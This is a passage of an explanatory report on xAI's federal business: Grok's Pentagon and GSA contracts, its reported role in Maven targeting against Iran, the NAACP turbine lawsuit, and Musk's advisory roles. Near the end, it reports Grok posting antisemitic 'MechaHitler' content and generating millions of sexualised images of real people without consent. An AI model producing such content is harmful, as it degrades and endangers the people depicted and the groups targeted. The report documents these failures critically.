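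Trump did not carry out his threat either. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. The government did not depend on xAI in the same way, yet the company did not visibly suffer. On July 14, less than six weeks after the quarrel, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won contracts with the same ceiling, so the award is poor evidence of special favour. But it suggests that xAI's sales did not depend on Musk and Trump being on good terms.

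Vice President JD Vance and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked privately to end the feud, according to Journal reporting cited in Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump and Musk* (2026). Musk's political spending probably helped. He had spent at least $250 million supporting Trump in the 2024 election, and by January 2026 he was giving to Republicans again and had met Vance and Trump's advisers to discuss midterm donations, according to The Nation (2026). In May he flew to China on Air Force One, one of only two executives invited aboard. In September he sat at the head table at the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

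### The Pentagon's panel on future warfare

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Musk to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. According to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026), this is Musk's first official advisory role since the feud.

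The three have 120 days to identify the weapons and technologies that American forces will need, and to propose ways to develop, test and field them. Hegseth's memo lists artificial intelligence first among the fields that will change how wars are fought. The findings are due by January 28, 2027, as a public report with a classified annex. According to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, is to commission the work through a partner organisation that the memo does not name.

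That last detail could affect which ethics rules apply. If the co-directors are special government employees, section 208 applies to them as it did to Musk in 2025. Members of a formal advisory committee can get a waiver more easily, because the government only has to find that its need for their services outweighs the conflict. If the co-directors work for the outside partner instead, the ban may not apply to them. The Pentagon does not appear to have said which arrangement it chose or what ethics rules the members must follow. The memo authorising the project is four paragraphs long (Turse, 2026, *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*).

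Three watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and POGO, sued the Pentagon on November 2 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and some openness when outsiders advise the government. According to Forster (2026), in *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing*, the groups object that Hegseth gave no notice in the Federal Register, where agencies announce such bodies, and did not consult the General Services Administration. They want the panel to comply or stop work. More than a dozen other members also have substantial financial interests in the panel's recommendations, according to CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026).

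The groups put SpaceX's defence contracts at about $8 billion and Anduril's at about $25 billion. Most of SpaceX's money is for rockets and satellites, but xAI now belongs to SpaceX and sells Grok to the Pentagon, so advice to buy more military AI could also benefit xAI. This conflict is easier to see than most of those at DOGE because Musk is advising a customer on what to buy, whereas his job at DOGE was to cut spending.

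### The $10 billion estimate

On October 30, 2026, the advocacy group Democracy Defenders Fund published the broadest tally of Musk's gains since he left DOGE. It found that his businesses had received at least $10 billion in new federal contracts and grants over 17 months, and that 11 executive departments and 14 independent agencies had taken actions benefiting the businesses. Its staff searched contract databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and hundreds of news articles, then compared these with official announcements.

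The group opposes Musk. In an earlier report, it asked the Office of Government Ethics to investigate whether he had broken conflict-of-interest law, according to beSpacific's *Cut to Shreds*, and in the new one it calls on Congress to bar government contractors from serving as special government employees. The total can in principle be checked because it comes from public sources. But it does not distinguish money spent from contract ceilings, or show what the companies would have won without Musk's connections.

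The earlier report counted $6.3 billion in new SpaceX deals during Musk's four months in government, which would mean that the monthly rate fell sharply after he left. This is probably because a few huge awards dominate any such count, which makes the two periods hard to compare. In April 2025, the Space Force gave SpaceX launch work worth an expected $5.9 billion, and two rivals also won large awards in the same competition.

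Little of the $10 billion can be traced to xAI. The group's summary gives no breakdown by company, and the contracts it singles out are ones the Pentagon awarded to SpaceX without competition. xAI's July 2025 Pentagon contract, if spent in full, would be 2% of the total. The group mostly describes other kinds of benefits to xAI, namely the Justice Department's help against a pollution suit (apparently the NAACP's) and the adoption of Grok in defence systems.

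## How Grok was sold to federal agencies and what they use it for

### The Pentagon award of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes and buys AI for the whole department, awarded the four contracts of July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. In the office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), its head, Doug Matty, mentioned uses in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not name any missions.

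Neither the Pentagon nor xAI appears to have published how much the Pentagon has committed to xAI under the contract, and the amount could be far below the ceiling. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found in its 2026 data that federal agencies had committed $7.2 billion under AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, or about 8%. At that rate, xAI would get about $16 million, though a single contract can differ greatly from the average.

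The office used its own purchasing authority, which it described as a way to buy as quickly as technology changes. A month earlier, OpenAI had received a $200 million award as a prototype "other transaction agreement", which avoids many of the usual procurement rules. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's work was due to finish in July 2026. It is unclear whether xAI's contract had the same form or end date.

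xAI launched Grok for Government on the day of the award. It offered to build custom models for national security customers, run them in classified settings and supply engineers with security clearances, Mathews reported.

### How xAI was chosen

A week before the award, an update to Grok caused it to post antisemitic messages on X, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised days before the Pentagon announced the contract, according to The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musks xAI competitors*. A Pentagon representative told Mathews that the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies. xAI did not comment.

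Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the contract on September 10. She cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months. Warren also pointed out that Musk had access to sensitive contracting and personnel data while he worked for the government. She saw no sign that the contract limited what he could do with national security data or with data about his competitors.

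Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government and whether it had gone through a DOGE review. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok and who would be accountable for its failures. She set a September 24 deadline for a response (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”*, 2025). No reply from the Pentagon appears to be public.

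Her evidence of favouritism was weak. It consisted mainly of one unnamed official's impression and Musk's earlier access, and three rivals had won contracts on the same terms. But a late addition to the list is what an outsider would expect to see if xAI had been favoured, and the department could have answered her first two questions with a yes or a no.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the whole programme. She argued that the military has always required independent assessment of suppliers' claims about safety-critical systems, and that popularity with commercial users cannot replace that assessment. Her criticism applied to all four companies but was most awkward for xAI, whose product had just failed in public.

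### The 42-cent agreement

In July 2025 xAI also joined the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices and terms for the whole federal government. Any federal office could then buy xAI's products. On September 25, GSA announced a much cheaper offer under OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals. Each agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 18 months, until March 2027, for $0.42 in total.

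According to GSA (2025), this agreement had the lowest price and longest term of any OneGov AI agreement up to then. It came after the agreements with the other frontier developers. PYMNTS compared the price with the $1 a year that OpenAI was charging for ChatGPT.

At this price, xAI would collect only $420 if a thousand federal organisations signed up. The company has also promised training and a team of engineers to help agencies install the software, and said it was "investing heavily" in that work, so it must be losing money on the basic offer.

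xAI's reward would come later. The agreement includes an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and compliance with federal security standards. An agency that has trained its staff on Grok and connected it to its own systems has a reason to pay for them. Government customers can also help a young supplier win others.

Two of xAI's rivals have already moved away from charging by the token, the small piece of text AI companies use to measure and bill for use. The table shows the terms in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for superintelligence) as of November 25, 2026.

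| Company | Federal price | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| OpenAI | 50% discount on tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% discount on tokens | January 2029 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now earn more when agencies use their models more. Their offers also cover state and local governments, while xAI's is open only to federal agencies. xAI's offer expires in March, and it is not yet known whether agencies will pay a commercial price for Grok after that.

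### Anthropic's refusal and the classified networks

At the end of February 2026, the government ended its contracts with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon turned to Google, OpenAI and xAI instead, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story published by Space War.

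xAI had taken the opposite position to Anthropic. Axios reported that February that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. Under such terms the law and the Pentagon's own policies still limit what the military does with the model, but xAI adds no prohibitions of its own.

The break made xAI more important to the Pentagon. In July 2025, xAI had been one of four companies given equal awards, and it had the weakest record in government work of the four. In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, who now heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in a sworn statement quoted by The Debrief that xAI was one of only three providers able to support critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. He expected this to remain so for the foreseeable future because a new supplier needs enormous resources to get its first certification.

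OpenAI and Google gained the same opportunity, so the dispute gave xAI no lead over them. GSA's November price list includes Anthropic, so the dispute did not permanently shut the company out of the civilian market.

### Grok on GenAI.mil

Most military staff use AI for office work, on a platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, and announced on December 22 that Grok would follow. Chu (2025) reported that staff might get access to Grok as soon as early 2026. Grok did not join the platform until August 31, 2026, alongside a military version of ChatGPT, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

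The version on GenAI.mil is branded Starshield AI, after SpaceX's line of military products. It is approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon says, for example, that purchasing staff can use it for market research and logisticians for supply chain management. Staff can also save instructions as "playbooks" for colleagues to reuse.

By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. They had done so before Grok was added, so the figure measures xAI's potential audience. The Pentagon does not appear to have published separate figures for Grok. Staff can switch between three chatbots on the platform, so they may not choose xAI's.

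Press reports in July 2026 also described talks on a large computing deal, but no signed contract appears to have followed.

### What the Pentagon swore about Grok and Maven

The most detailed official account of Grok's military use comes from the Justice Department's June 15, 2026, motion to dismiss the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI. The department attached a sworn declaration by Stanley to show that Grok mattered to national security.

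Much of the declaration concerns the Maven Smart System, software that includes Grok as one component and brings military data together on one screen. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video. An operator can then select a target and compare the available aircraft or weapons, for instance by how soon they could strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

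The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) states that Grok, working through Maven, enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Many news reports repeated the claim.

As quoted by The Debrief, Stanley swore that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is the Maven system) had enabled the strikes. The lawyers replaced the quoted phrase with Grok's name and put Maven in brackets.

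Stanley cited the strikes as an example of how the department uses the Grok Gov Model, the version adapted for government, and called them a testament to the efficiency it had made possible. He also swore that the model was deployed in Maven and supported targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. But he did not say that it chose any of the 2,000 targets, or explain what it did during those 96 hours.

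He also gave no dates for its use, as Spill notes. The dates matter because Maven originally ran on Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that the military was still using Claude in the war. If the 96 hours fell early in the campaign, Claude may have done much of the work that the Justice Department credited to Grok. In May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that wider use of Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours, but that claim was also about the whole system.

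His declaration is still the best available evidence, because he runs the office responsible for the technology and was under oath. But he gave the declaration to help the government win a motion, and he had reason to present Grok as indispensable.

Stanley called Grok's continued availability a matter of "paramount national security". This is hard to reconcile with his evidence that two other providers can work on the same networks. He also said Grok had features no other frontier model offered, which might explain why the other two could not replace it, but the brief does not identify those features. He warned that a shortage of energy or computing power could stop the Pentagon from deploying, refining and upgrading the model. However, xAI rents computing capacity to other AI companies and could presumably keep some of it for the Pentagon.

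### The turbine lawsuit

The NAACP filed the suit on April 14, 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. It accuses xAI of powering its data centres with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that lack the required permits and pollution controls. It is asking the court to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits and to fine the company $124,426 for each day of violation.

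xAI argues that the turbines are temporary and mobile because they sit on trailers, and so do not need the permits that apply to stationary sources of pollution. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this. The NAACP replies that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two articulated lorries parked end to end, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The Clean Air Act allows the government to join any citizen suit, and the Justice Department argued that this right includes the power to end one. It said the executive branch should decide whether to seek the fines because they would go to the Treasury. It also told the court that judges may not review its reasons for wanting a case dismissed. The department did not ask the court to decide who was right about the permits, and under its argument the judge could dismiss the case without deciding whether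 Stanley's claims about Grok were true.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the theory in October, letting the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the NAACP was entitled to sue and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

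The judge has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law, but her finding about mobile sources damages its main defence. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI tried to pause the case by telling the federal appeals court for the region that the armed forces rely on Grok for targeting. The federal contracts have given xAI a powerful ally and an argument against environmental enforcement, but neither has stopped the suit.

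### Grok's safety record

Grok failed in public again soon after the Pentagon agreed to put it on GenAI.mil. X users found that it would edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days in December 2025 and January 2026. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of them probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that just over 3 million contained sexualised images of men, women or children. The *Class Action Complaint* over the images cites both estimates.

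Some users tried to turn photographs into child sexual abuse material. In a February 2026 letter, Public Citizen (2026) called such content incompatible with federal procurement and with the White House budget office's AI safety rules. It argued that the images resulted from systematic failures at xAI.

The Pentagon uses Grok for Government, which runs in restricted systems, rather than the chatbot on X, and military staff have little reason to ask it for pictures of women. But the Pentagon relies on derivatives of xAI's commercial models, according to Stanley, and xAI decides how much to test them before release. The July 2025 posts are especially relevant to a buyer because an update caused them, so a model that passed an agency's checks in June could have behaved very differently in July.

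The agencies' own evaluations provide limited and mixed evidence. Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal* reports that GSA's AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 before the 42-cent agreement and found Grok 4 suitable under the agency's guidelines. But the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability.

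In May 2026 xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, examine its models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft made similar agreements at the same time. xAI had won a $200 million Pentagon contract ten months earlier, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted such testing in 2024, before they won Pentagon contracts of the same size.
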